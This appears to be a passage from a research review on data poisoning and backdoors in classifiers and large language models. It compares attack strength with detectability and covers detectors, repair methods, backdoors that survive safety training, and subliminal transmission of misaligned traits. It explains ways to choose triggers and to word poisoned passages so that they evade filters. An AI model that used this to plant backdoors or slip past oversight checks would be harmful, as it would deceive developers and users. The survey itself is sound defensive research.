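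The attacker picks a random direction and makes a poison p of length r in that direction, with the label +1. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every clean example. Let τ be the largest absolute cosine between p and any clean example.

For a linear classifier with weights θ, training minimises ½‖θ‖² plus C times the sum of the hinge losses. Suppose the trained model still gives the poison a score below 1. Its hinge loss is then above zero, so it contributes Cr² to its own score. Each clean example can reduce that score by at most CτRr, which gives

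θ · p ≥ Cr² − CnτRr

If r is large enough, the right-hand side exceeds 1, which contradicts the starting assumption. The poison's score must therefore be at least 1 whenever

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds B copies of p to an input. The input's own score is at least −B and the copies add at least B, so the total is never negative and the model always outputs +1.

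The guarantee can require an enormous poison. In a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training examples of 3,072 features each, a random direction will very probably have a cosine below 0.09 with every example. The formula then requires a poison up to 4,500 times as long as the longest clean input, which any distance filter would catch. As usual, using fewer poisons means making each one larger, and here a single poison has to outweigh the worst possible combination of 50,000 clean examples.

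In practice the clean examples mostly cancel out, and much shorter poisons worked. Peinemann and colleagues tested seven datasets, and on three of them, including spam and CIFAR-10, the poison was no longer than the longest clean example. In the classification tests, every input with the trigger then got the attacker's label, and clean accuracy fell modestly at most. For CIFAR-10, however, the pattern the attacker had to add at test time was about four times as long as the longest clean image.

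If the attacker knows an unused direction, τ is zero and the required length falls to 1/√C, however large the dataset is. Such a poison could pass a distance filter, but a defender who checked for values that never occur in clean data would find it immediately. The theorem shows that one poison can be enough, but Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave out of their study whether it would be detected.

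Their result for neural networks also requires very wide layers, no bias terms, weights that stay close to their random starting values during training, and an attacker who knows how fast the output can change near the poison.

### More poison, more success and easier detection

Lukas and Kerschbaum changed only the number of poisons and measured both the attack's success and its detectability. Their detector examines the trained model and needs some trusted images but not the training data. It builds on Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign any image to one chosen class. If a very small pattern is enough, the class may have a backdoor.

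The weakness of Neural Cleanse is that clean models also respond to the patterns it searches for. In one CIFAR-10 search, it produced a pattern that looked like an aeroplane, so the model answered "aeroplane". To avoid this, Lukas and Kerschbaum make a repaired copy of the suspect model, then search for a pattern that changes the suspect model's answer while the repaired copy still answers correctly. A planted trigger should meet this condition, whereas an aeroplane should not because both models should respond to it.

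Their simplest attack put a tiny picture of an apple, 3 pixels by 3 on CIFAR-10, in the poisoned images. In the dirty-label version, the attacker took images from any class and gave them the target label. In the clean-label version, the attacker added the apple only to images that already belonged to the target class. The AUC measures how well the detector separated backdoored models from clean ones:

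| Attack | Dataset | Poisons | Poison rate | Attack success rate | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirty-label | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.01% | 69% | 0.56 |
| Dirty-label | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 99% | 0.80 |
| Clean-label | CIFAR-10 | 750 | 1.5% | 60% | 0.81 |
| Dirty-label | ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 3% | 0.57 |
| Dirty-label | ImageNet | 4,000 | 0.3% | 93% | 0.96 |

For a given attack and dataset, adding more poison made the attack succeed more often but also made it easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, detectability rose little once the attack nearly always worked. The trade-off was much better for the attacker on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. With five poisons on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the detector's AUC was barely better than guessing. At about the same AUC on ImageNet, the attack succeeded only 3% of the time.

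The clean-label result reverses the usual ranking, in which clean-label attacks are stealthier. Lukas and Kerschbaum describe models poisoned this way as slightly easier to detect at the same attack success rate, although the gap in the example above is large. Clean-label attacks are probably easier to detect here because the model can already classify a correctly labelled image without using the apple, so it learns little about the trigger from each poisoned image and the attacker needs far more of them.

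A person checking the training labels would rank the two attacks the other way, since the five dirty-label images are visibly mislabeled and the 750 clean-label ones are not. The ranking also depends on the trigger. One clean-label attack used a trigger computed to fool a similar network. With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 98% of the time at an AUC of 0.68, while 50 dirty-label apple poisons succeeded every time at 0.76.

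Across different triggers, an attack's success rate predicted its detectability poorly. An attack that added fake reflections to CIFAR-10 images succeeded only 38% of the time but had an AUC of 0.70, higher than the computed trigger's. The trade-off was therefore much clearer when an attacker adjusted the amount of poison than when an attacker switched triggers. These AUCs are imprecise because they come from about 20 models per setting on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.

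### Repairing the model without finding the poison

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without identifying any poisoned examples. Lukas and Kerschbaum retrain the suspect model on a small set of trusted images, aiming to make its internal features as different as possible from the old ones while keeping its parameters close to their old values and its classifications of the trusted images correct. The trusted images help preserve the features needed for ordinary classification but do nothing to preserve the response to the trigger.

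With 500 trusted images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the new method reduced the success rate of all six attacks to 4% or less and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The best alternative, ordinary retraining with a penalty on large weights, left success rates between 6% and 64%. On ImageNet, the new method needed 2.5% of the data to reduce every attack's success rate to 5% or less. Each figure comes from a single run.

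Using little poison has another drawback for the attacker, because the model loses less accuracy when it is repaired. A CIFAR-10 model with 10 poisoned examples lost about one percentage point of accuracy during repair, while one with 2,000 lost nearly two.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed an attack against their own defence. They split the trigger into eight parts, put only one part in each poisoned image, and showed the model several parts at once to activate the backdoor. At least 35% of attempts still succeeded after repair, even with 5% trusted data, but the detector found the poisoned models easily. None of the data poisoning attacks they tried was both hard to detect and hard to repair.

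### Choosing a less conspicuous trigger

An attacker can also keep the number of poisons fixed and change what they contain. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues did this to classifiers that separate Windows malware from harmless programs in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026). They used models built from many decision trees and two collections of program data, EMBER 2018 and part of EMBER 2024.

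The attacker poisons harmless programs, which keep their correct label, by setting a fixed group of 17 or 19 features to chosen values, called the trigger. If the model learns to associate the trigger with harmless software, malware that carries it can get through. The success rate is the share of malware that the clean model catches but the backdoored model lets through once the trigger is added.

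Utomo and colleagues compared eight ways to choose the values, always at a poison rate of 1%. The attacker poisoned either random harmless programs or those most similar to malware. To measure detectability, the researchers used Isolation Forest, a filter that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that end up alone after only a few splits. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the share of poisons that the filter caught:

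| Trigger values | 2018, random programs | 2018, malware-like programs | 2024, random programs | 2024, malware-like programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare values (MinPopulation) | 78%, 100% | 98%, 100% | 16%, 100% | 99%, 100% |
| Values at the 95th percentile (Quantile95) | 46%, 26% | 94%, 6% | 10%, 23% | 93%, 29% |
| Harmless-looking values that occur together (CombinedSHAP) | 47%, 0% | 87%, 0% | 7%, 1% | 72%, 3% |
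| Low-influence values that occur together (CorrCountAbsSHAP) | 29%, 4% | 79%, 1% | 11%, 3% | 99%, 10% |
| Values from a typical harmless program (BenignPrototype) | 6%, 0% | 43%, 0% | 3%, 0% | 67%, 0% |

When the attacker poisoned random programs, the trade-off was clear. The filter caught at least 83% of the poisons for four of the eight methods and at most 26% for the other four. On both datasets, each of the four easily caught methods had a higher success rate than any of the other four.

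Poisoning malware-like programs broke this pattern, making several choices both effective and hard to catch. CombinedSHAP reached an 87% success rate on the 2018 data, and the filter caught none of its poisons. CorrCountAbsSHAP reached 99% on the 2024 data, with 10% caught. Malware-like programs lie close to the boundary between the two classes, where the model's predictions are less certain, so each poison affects its training more. This raised the success rate without making the trigger values more unusual.

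Two other filters mostly ranked the methods in the same order by how easy they were to catch, but their catch rates differed. With malware-like programs, a filter that groups similar examples caught 27% to 44% of the Quantile95 and CorrCountAbsSHAP poisons, while one that looks for a dominant direction caught 1% to 10%. Utomo and colleagues don't report the success rate after filtering, so the remaining damage is unknown. They also changed only the lists of features and did not build working programs with the trigger. Results varied between runs, and the 79% for CorrCountAbsSHAP on the 2018 data has a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs.

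### Finding hidden poisons from a few known ones

Clean-label poisons that get past people and many filters may still resemble one another. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses this resemblance to find the rest of the poisons after someone has confirmed a few.

The defender trains a network on a separate image collection so that images of the same class have similar features. SAGE then compares each training image with a set of confirmed examples, by default 2 poisons and 20 clean images, and gives more weight to the examples that the image most resembles. It removes the image if the poisons receive at least half of the total weight. Since the clean examples outnumber the poisons ten to one, an image is removed only if it resembles the poisons much more closely than it resembles a typical clean example.

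As reported earlier, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons on CIFAR-10. After their removal, feature collision and bullseye polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean, but these clean images made up at most about 1% of the training set. Accuracy still fell from about 95% to 90% in the gradient-matching tests, much as it had with Deep k-NN.

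SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found only 126 of 250 bullseye polytope poisons, though that was enough to cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. It also did less well against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, lowering their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46% at a poison rate of 1%. One competing filter did better against all four, but it discarded so much data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

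These results show that poisons can be detected as a group even when they are correctly labelled images with only faint changes. However, the results depend on someone first finding and confirming two poisons, which is difficult when inspectors miss most of them. No attacker in these tests tried to evade SAGE.

Making the poison more visible doesn't always make a given targeted attack more successful. In the earlier comparison by Han and colleagues, larger pixel changes improved the success rate of gradient matching but not of bullseye polytope, which only became easier for Deep k-NN to catch.

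### When the warning sign disappears

The experiments leave open whether a successful backdoor must leave a trace in the model. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Diego Granziol works out how a backdoor's success relates to one kind of trace, the curvature of the loss as the input changes. If a small change to the input in one direction affects the loss unusually strongly, that direction may reveal the trigger.

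The theory uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts an input's label from its similarity to the training examples and is an exact model of certain very wide neural networks. The attacker adds m poisons with the same wrong label, clustered tightly around one point. Let d be the distance from a triggered test input to that cluster, and let b be the distance over which similarity fades. With a bell-shaped similarity function, the poisons change the model's output on the triggered input by

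E = A × exp(−d²/2b²)

where A = m/(c + m) for a wrong label of 1, and c depends on the size of the dataset and the penalty on large parameters. The effect first grows in proportion to the number of poisons and then levels off. The main part of the curvature signal at that input is

signal = (d²/b⁴) × E²

If d stays the same, the signal grows with the square of the effect. This is a precise version of the trade-off, and it favours weak attacks because halving the effect cuts the signal to a quarter.

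The exception arises when d is small. With A and b both equal to 1, the formulas give:

| Distance from the triggered input to the poisons | Effect on the output | Curvature signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

As the triggered input approaches the poisons, the effect reaches its maximum and the signal vanishes. This happens because the poisons in effect add a smooth hill to the model's output, and a hill is flat at the top. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime, and his plain-language summary describes it as a "twilight zone". The triggered input must be nearly identical to the poisons, but the poisons don't have to copy clean training examples. A linear model has no flat top, so an attacker can't escape the trade-off this way.

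Real images with the same trigger can differ greatly in their pixels, but a deep network may still give them similar features. When Granziol tested this on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 1%, adding the trigger to images from other classes cut the distance between their average last-layer features and the target class to 20–30% of its original value. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backdoor also started to work at lower poison rates than were needed to make the trigger visible in the direction of greatest curvature.

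A trigger that slightly warped the whole image was harder for a person to notice than a small added shape, but Granziol found it easier to detect with the curvature test.

A developer can weaken a backdoor without having to detect it first, by penalising the model for reacting strongly to small input changes, but this also lowers accuracy. In one test at a poison rate of 2%, a tenfold increase in the penalty cut the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 7% and the model's accuracy from 81% to 75%. Training for five times as long with the stronger penalty raised accuracy to 79%, but it also raised the success rate to 71%.

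The proof assumes that the cluster accounts for nearly all of the change at the triggered input, and it covers only this curvature signal. Another kind of detector, such as one that reconstructs triggers, could still find a backdoor in the twilight zone.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who trains the model can hide a backdoor much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

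One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker alters the model so that a valid signature hidden in the input changes its output. Someone who can only query the altered model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which its output differs from the original's. This works for any classifier, and the attacker doesn't need the training data.

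The second construction resists detection even by a defender who can read all the parameters and the training data. It applies to certain training methods that generate random features and then learn how to combine them. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test that distinguishes the resulting model from a clean one could also be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

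In both cases the training data can be entirely clean, so filtering it wouldn't help. These results therefore don't show that someone who only contributes data can do the same. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably fail their strictest test, because existing defences can find the traces it leaves in a model's features.

Lukas and Kerschbaum saw a similar difference in practice. They let an attacker control training and store the backdoor in a small random subset of the parameters. At least 75% of attempts still succeeded after repair, with an AUC of no more than 0.66. None of their data poisoning attacks achieved both.

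Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what poisoning can hide. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the attacker can convey it to the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model then has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples could run the same training and recover the rule equally well. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

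Kaneko tested this on four language models with triggers made of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one number in a secret position, models trained on 10,000 poisoned triggers recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with as many examples reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the models and the defender stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the models had memorised most of the training examples.

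The theorem does not cover an attacker who tailors the poisoned inputs, and not just their labels, to the secret rule. It also applies only once the defender has enough examples of triggers to recover the rule, so it doesn't help a developer who doesn't yet know that the model has a backdoor.

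## Does the trade-off hold for large language models?

Experiments published in 2025 suggest that backdooring a large language model takes a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, so the poison rate an attacker needs falls as training sets grow. If backdoors needed a fixed poison rate instead, larger models would be harder to attack, because they are usually trained on more text. A common rule is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter, which comes to 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. At a poison rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have to supply 260 million of those tokens.

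### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size.

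The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of a genuine passage, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from general text. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

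With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing many of them into one training batch made each less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

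The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisons to pass an 80% success rate at each size. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset a hundred times larger would need only about five more poisons, though they warn that other formulas could fit as well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, had a much larger effect. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisons needed from 20 to 90.

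Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. That can't explain why the amount of clean text made little difference to models of the same size. A more likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken the model's response to the trigger. Ordinary text can counteract an attack on overall quality, and the earlier experiments on language models found that the damage from such an attack depends on the poison rate.

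The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can change with the amount of clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean fine-tuning data can make a fixed set of poisons more effective. If every poisoned example contains both the trigger and some other feature, those examples alone don't show which of the two predicts the bad output. Clean examples that contain only the other feature show that it doesn't, so the model learns to rely on the trigger. The paper also cites the opposite result for a backdoor planted through human preference ratings, which failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned.

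### Rare documents that still look odd

A constant number of poisons helps the attacker most against spot checks. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, someone who read 10,000 random documents from the smallest model's standard training set would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisons, compared with about 1% for the largest model.

An automatic filter checks every document, so it would check the poisons however rare they are. Each poison contains several hundred random tokens, which are about as unlike ordinary text as a document can get. A filter that flagged 0.1% of the clean documents by mistake would delete 260,000 of them from the largest model's training set, or more than 1,000 for each poison. The developer could easily tolerate losing a thousandth of the data. Souly and colleagues didn't test any such filter, so their result shows that a small number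 of poisons is enough, but not that those poisons would reach the training set.

The finished models were harder to tell from clean ones. On eight standard benchmarks, a backdoored Pythia model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's. At first, some phrases that resembled the trigger also activated the backdoor, which could have revealed it. Further training on clean text soon corrected most of these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

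### Which behaviours survive later training

Before releasing a chatbot, developers train the pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A backdoor from pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives this training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether four behaviours planted by poisoning would survive it, using models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens of data, 0.1% of which was poisoned, then trained it to be a safe and helpful assistant.

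The last column gives the researchers' own judgement of how the documents would fare against common filters, which they did not test:

| Behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after later training | Could filters catch the documents? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of responses | Perhaps, by their high perplexity |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack | Probably not |
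| Favouring a chosen product or false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice | Probably not |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe responses | Some of them, by their toxic content |

The two behaviours with the most ordinary-looking documents both survived. The attack on beliefs is especially hard to notice because its poisons are plain English conversations, for instance about which of two printers is more reliable. It needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks the model to compare them. But the damage is narrow, and a general test of the model's accuracy would probably miss it.

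Zhang and colleagues tried lower poison rates only for the gibberish attack, the most effective of the four. It clearly survived later training at a rate of 0.001%, or about 1 million tokens, but not at the next rate they tried, 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens. This is compatible with the later study by Souly and colleagues, in which attacks with about 168,000 poisoned tokens failed and those with 420,000 succeeded. But the two studies used different poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor before any later training. Because Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, their experiments couldn't show whether the number of poisoned tokens or the poison rate mattered.

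Later training may remove a backdoor more easily when it teaches the opposite behaviour. Safety training gives a model many examples of refusing harmful requests, but none of responding sensibly to a gibberish trigger. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their language-switching models to answer German questions in English, about 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the same kind of training brought the rate on Pythia close to zero. A developer who didn't know which behaviour to train against might have less success.

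Another explanation for the failure of the harmful-request backdoor, offered by Zhang and colleagues, is that their models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour. The trigger still changed the models' responses, often into incoherent text. Souly and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, which requires access that someone posting text on the web doesn't have.

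All of these pretraining studies measured what a chatbot writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether pretraining poison can make an AI agent carry out a harmful action even after all of its later training.

### The price of correct labels

When language models are used to classify text, an attacker can give the poisoned examples either wrong or correct labels. Fendley and colleagues report that one attack reached a 90% success rate with a poison rate of 0.145% when the labels were wrong, but needed 1.5% when they were correct. This suggests that an attack with correct labels requires about ten times as much poison.

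The original study, by Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Trigger Word Insertion*, gives a less tidy picture. The 0.145% comes from film reviews and the 1.5% from news articles. The denominators differ too, because Zeng and colleagues define the rate for correct labels as a share of the target class instead of the whole training set. Converting their results to numbers of examples makes the comparison fairer:

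| Dataset | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 10 poisons, 90% success | About 108 poisons, 93% success | 11 |
| News articles (AG News) | 10 poisons, 97% success | About 450 poisons, over 95% success | 45 |

The penalty is therefore about tenfold on the reviews and much larger on the news articles. The penalty on the news articles could be even larger, because one passage in the paper describes the 1.5% as a share of all the articles, which would mean about 1,800 poisons.

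Zeng and colleagues achieved these low numbers by choosing both the trigger and the examples to poison. Their triggers for film reviews included "stunning", a word that already pushed a clean model towards the answer "positive". They also used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, so the exact rates may not apply to a modern chatbot.

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) found a similar gap in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model with 80 million parameters to judge film reviews, using the phrase "tell me seriously" as the trigger. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with 17 wrongly labelled poisons and 99% of the time with 181 correctly labelled ones. The ratio is again about 11, although they put the general figure at 25 or more. As with images, the model learns less about the trigger from each correctly labelled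 example.

The extra poisons in an attack with correct labels make the trigger easier to find by counting words. Raghuram and colleagues compared how often each word occurred in positive and negative reviews. When they used correct labels and the trigger "seriously", the word appeared in 185 positive reviews and 11 negative ones, and it ranked first among the suspected triggers. With wrong labels, about 17 poisons were enough for a success rate above 95%, and the trigger ranked only 639th. But a person checking labels would again spot the wrong ones more easily.

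### Poisoned passages in retrieval systems

The attacks on retrieved documents mentioned earlier plant false passages among the documents a language model searches for answers, without changing its training data. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues placed one such passage among ten and tried to detect it by its unusually large influence on the answer.

They estimate this influence from attention weights, numbers that control how much the model draws on each input token while writing each output token. A passage's score is its share of the total weight that the model gives to all the passages while writing the response. If ten passages received equal weight, each would score 10% and the variance of the scores would be zero. If one scored 28% and the others 8% each, the variance would be 36.

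The researchers set the filter's threshold at 26.2, based on the typical variance for clean passages. When the variance is above this, the filter removes the passage with the highest score and recalculates. It stops once the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted.

The table shows some of the results. In the attacks marked "instruction", the false passage tells the model what to answer, and in those marked "content", it presents false information:

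| Model, question set and attack | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter | Correct answers, no filter | Correct answers, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA, instruction | 88.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA, content | 23.4% | 8.6% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o, RealtimeQA, content | 26.6% | 9.2% | 55.6% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version), Natural Questions, instruction | 33.0% | 19.3% | 33.3% | 38.6% |

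GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, so the researchers used Mistral 7B's instead. When there was no attack, the filter lowered accuracy by an average of 4 to 6 percentage points. In a separate test, a detector was given a clean and a poisoned set of passages for the same question. It correctly identified the poisoned set 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

Choudhary and colleagues then designed attacks to get past their own filter. The words that attract the most attention tend to state or imply the false answer. Removing them makes the passage less conspicuous but also less persuasive, so the attacker must search for wording that balances the two. These attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time in tests with 20 questions per dataset. They took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per question and required access to the model's internals and the exact text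 of the other passages.

The defence assumes that most passages are clean, that they agree on the right answer and that at least two of them contain it. If only one genuine passage has the answer, the filter may remove it for attracting too much attention. Attention is a convenient proxy for a passage's influence, but the researchers don't claim that it measures causal influence. An attacker who knows that the filter uses attention can partly suppress it.

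Choudhary and colleagues call an attack perfectly stealthy if no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can pick out the poisoned set more often than by guessing. They leave open whether an attacker could meet this standard and still control the answer. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues don't settle the question, because planting them requires control of the model's training.

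### Traits that pass through filtered data

A filter that reads examples one at a time will find little to remove if their content is entirely innocent. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. The same method transmitted misaligned behaviour. According to the published version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the effect persisted after the researchers removed references to the trait.

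A simplified example shows how this could get past inspection. Suppose the trait makes the teacher choose one particular number 11% of the time instead of 10%. A single choice reveals almost nothing, but over 10,000 choices the number would appear about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, a difference more than three times the variation expected by chance. To notice this, a defender would have to examine the dataset as a whole and know how often the number should appear.

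Later work extended the effect from numbers to ordinary prose. The attack by Draganov and colleagues, which survived 11 defences, used short answers written by a teacher model with a hidden instruction to favour a target such as the United Kingdom. The researchers discarded answers that matched any of about 100 patterns, including "Parliament" and "sterling". Another language model, which they had told about the attack, then rated each remaining answer three times, and they discarded any that showed even slight favour towards the target. The answers that remained seemed only to encourage brevity.

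*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) notes that some associations with the target remained in that data, which might help a defender. In its own experiments, traits passed through faithful paraphrases in which keyword analysis found no trace of them, even when the text contradicted the trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that estimating how much each example affects the trained model is not a reliable solution either.

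Several things limit what an attacker could do with this. In the original experiments the student and teacher started as the same model, though Draganov and colleagues have transmitted preferences between different models. Nature Asia, summarising the original study, notes that the traits were simple and the mechanism unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If so, it may not occur when a developer trains the whole model.

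The attacker may also need a lot of poisoned data. According to *Homeopathic Learning*, earlier researchers almost eliminated the effect by taking 25% of the data from a teacher without the trait, and one attack based on subliminal signals mainly used fully poisoned datasets. The gibberish backdoor, by contrast, needed very few documents but made each one conspicuous. However, *Homeopathic Learning* also cites a subliminal backdoor for political bias that used poison rates between 0.5% and 20%, and in some of its own experiments, more clean data strengthened the transmission.

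Examining the whole dataset works better than reading individual examples. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for a written instruction that would explain the data. They show that, in theory, a dataset from a teacher with a hidden instruction is enough to identify that instruction. In practice, their method recovered traits from mixtures of subliminal and unrelated data, and in some settings it found a trait that the student had failed to learn.

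A developer can also test the trained student, but has to know what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student often picks up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss the change.

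## Which features of the data, the learner and the attacker's access change the trade-off?

Whether a student model picks up its teacher's hidden trait can depend on which model it started from and how the developer fine-tunes it. The success of other kinds of poisoning depends at least as much on the setting. An attack that ruins a spam filter may do little to a classifier of handwritten digits, and an attack that nearly always worked in its original tests may fail against a different network.

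### Why some datasets resist poisoning

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared four attacks on linear classifiers, including three that Koh and colleagues developed, at a poison ratio of 3% and with no filter. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the rise in error ranged from about 2 to 33 percentage points across datasets.

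The proposed explanation for the range uses the clean model's weights w to give each input x a score, w·x. Separability is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Constraint size is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a permitted poison can have. If the classes are compact and far apart, the boundary can move a long way without crossing many examples. A small constraint size limits how much each poison can shift the boundary.

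Doubling all the weights would double all three quantities without changing any predictions, so Suya and colleagues compare ratios. These are the results for support vector machines:

| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error | Separability ÷ spread | Separability ÷ constraint size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digit 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
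| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digit 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dog or fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron spam, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to vulnerability. Removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the clean boundary almost eliminated the clean error, but the attack did as much damage as before. The Adult classifier gets more than a fifth of its cases wrong without poison, and poisoning added little to that error.

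The damage depends both on how well separated the classes are relative to their spread and on how extreme the permitted poisons can be. Dogs and fish are slightly better separated by this measure than 4s and 9s, but poisoning did more damage to the dog-fish classifier, probably because the permitted poisons could be more extreme.

Suya and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for any attack. With the hinge loss, and leaving out the penalty on large weights, it is

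poisoned error ≤ clean loss + ε × (1 + constraint size)

where ε is the poison ratio. This resembles the certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues, evaluated at the clean model. Suppose the clean loss is 0.02 and the poison ratio is 3%. With a constraint size of 3, the error can't exceed 14%. With a constraint size of 50, the limit is 155%, which rules nothing out. Separability and spread enter through the clean loss, which is low when few examples lie near the boundary.

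The best possible attack can be worked out exactly for a simplified problem with one input, where the two classes follow normal distributions with equal spread and the learner chooses only a threshold and which side of it counts as positive. The best attack puts all the poisoned points at the two ends of the permitted range, each with the label that belongs at the other end. If the range is wide enough, this reverses the classifier, which then gets wrong everything it used to get right. Otherwise it only moves the threshold. A shift of half a standard deviation raises the error from 15.9% to 18.8% if the class averages are two standard deviations apart, but only from 2.3% to 3.7% if they are four apart.

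The evidence from real datasets is mainly a correlation across seven tasks, two of which are nearly the same. The ratios in the table come only from test examples that the clean model classified correctly. For Adult, ratios computed on all the test data tracked the final error but not the rise in error. Even with this restriction, Adult is an exception in the logistic regression results, because it had a lower ratio of separability to spread than the dog and fish photographs, but its error rose by 2.5 points compared with their 6.8.

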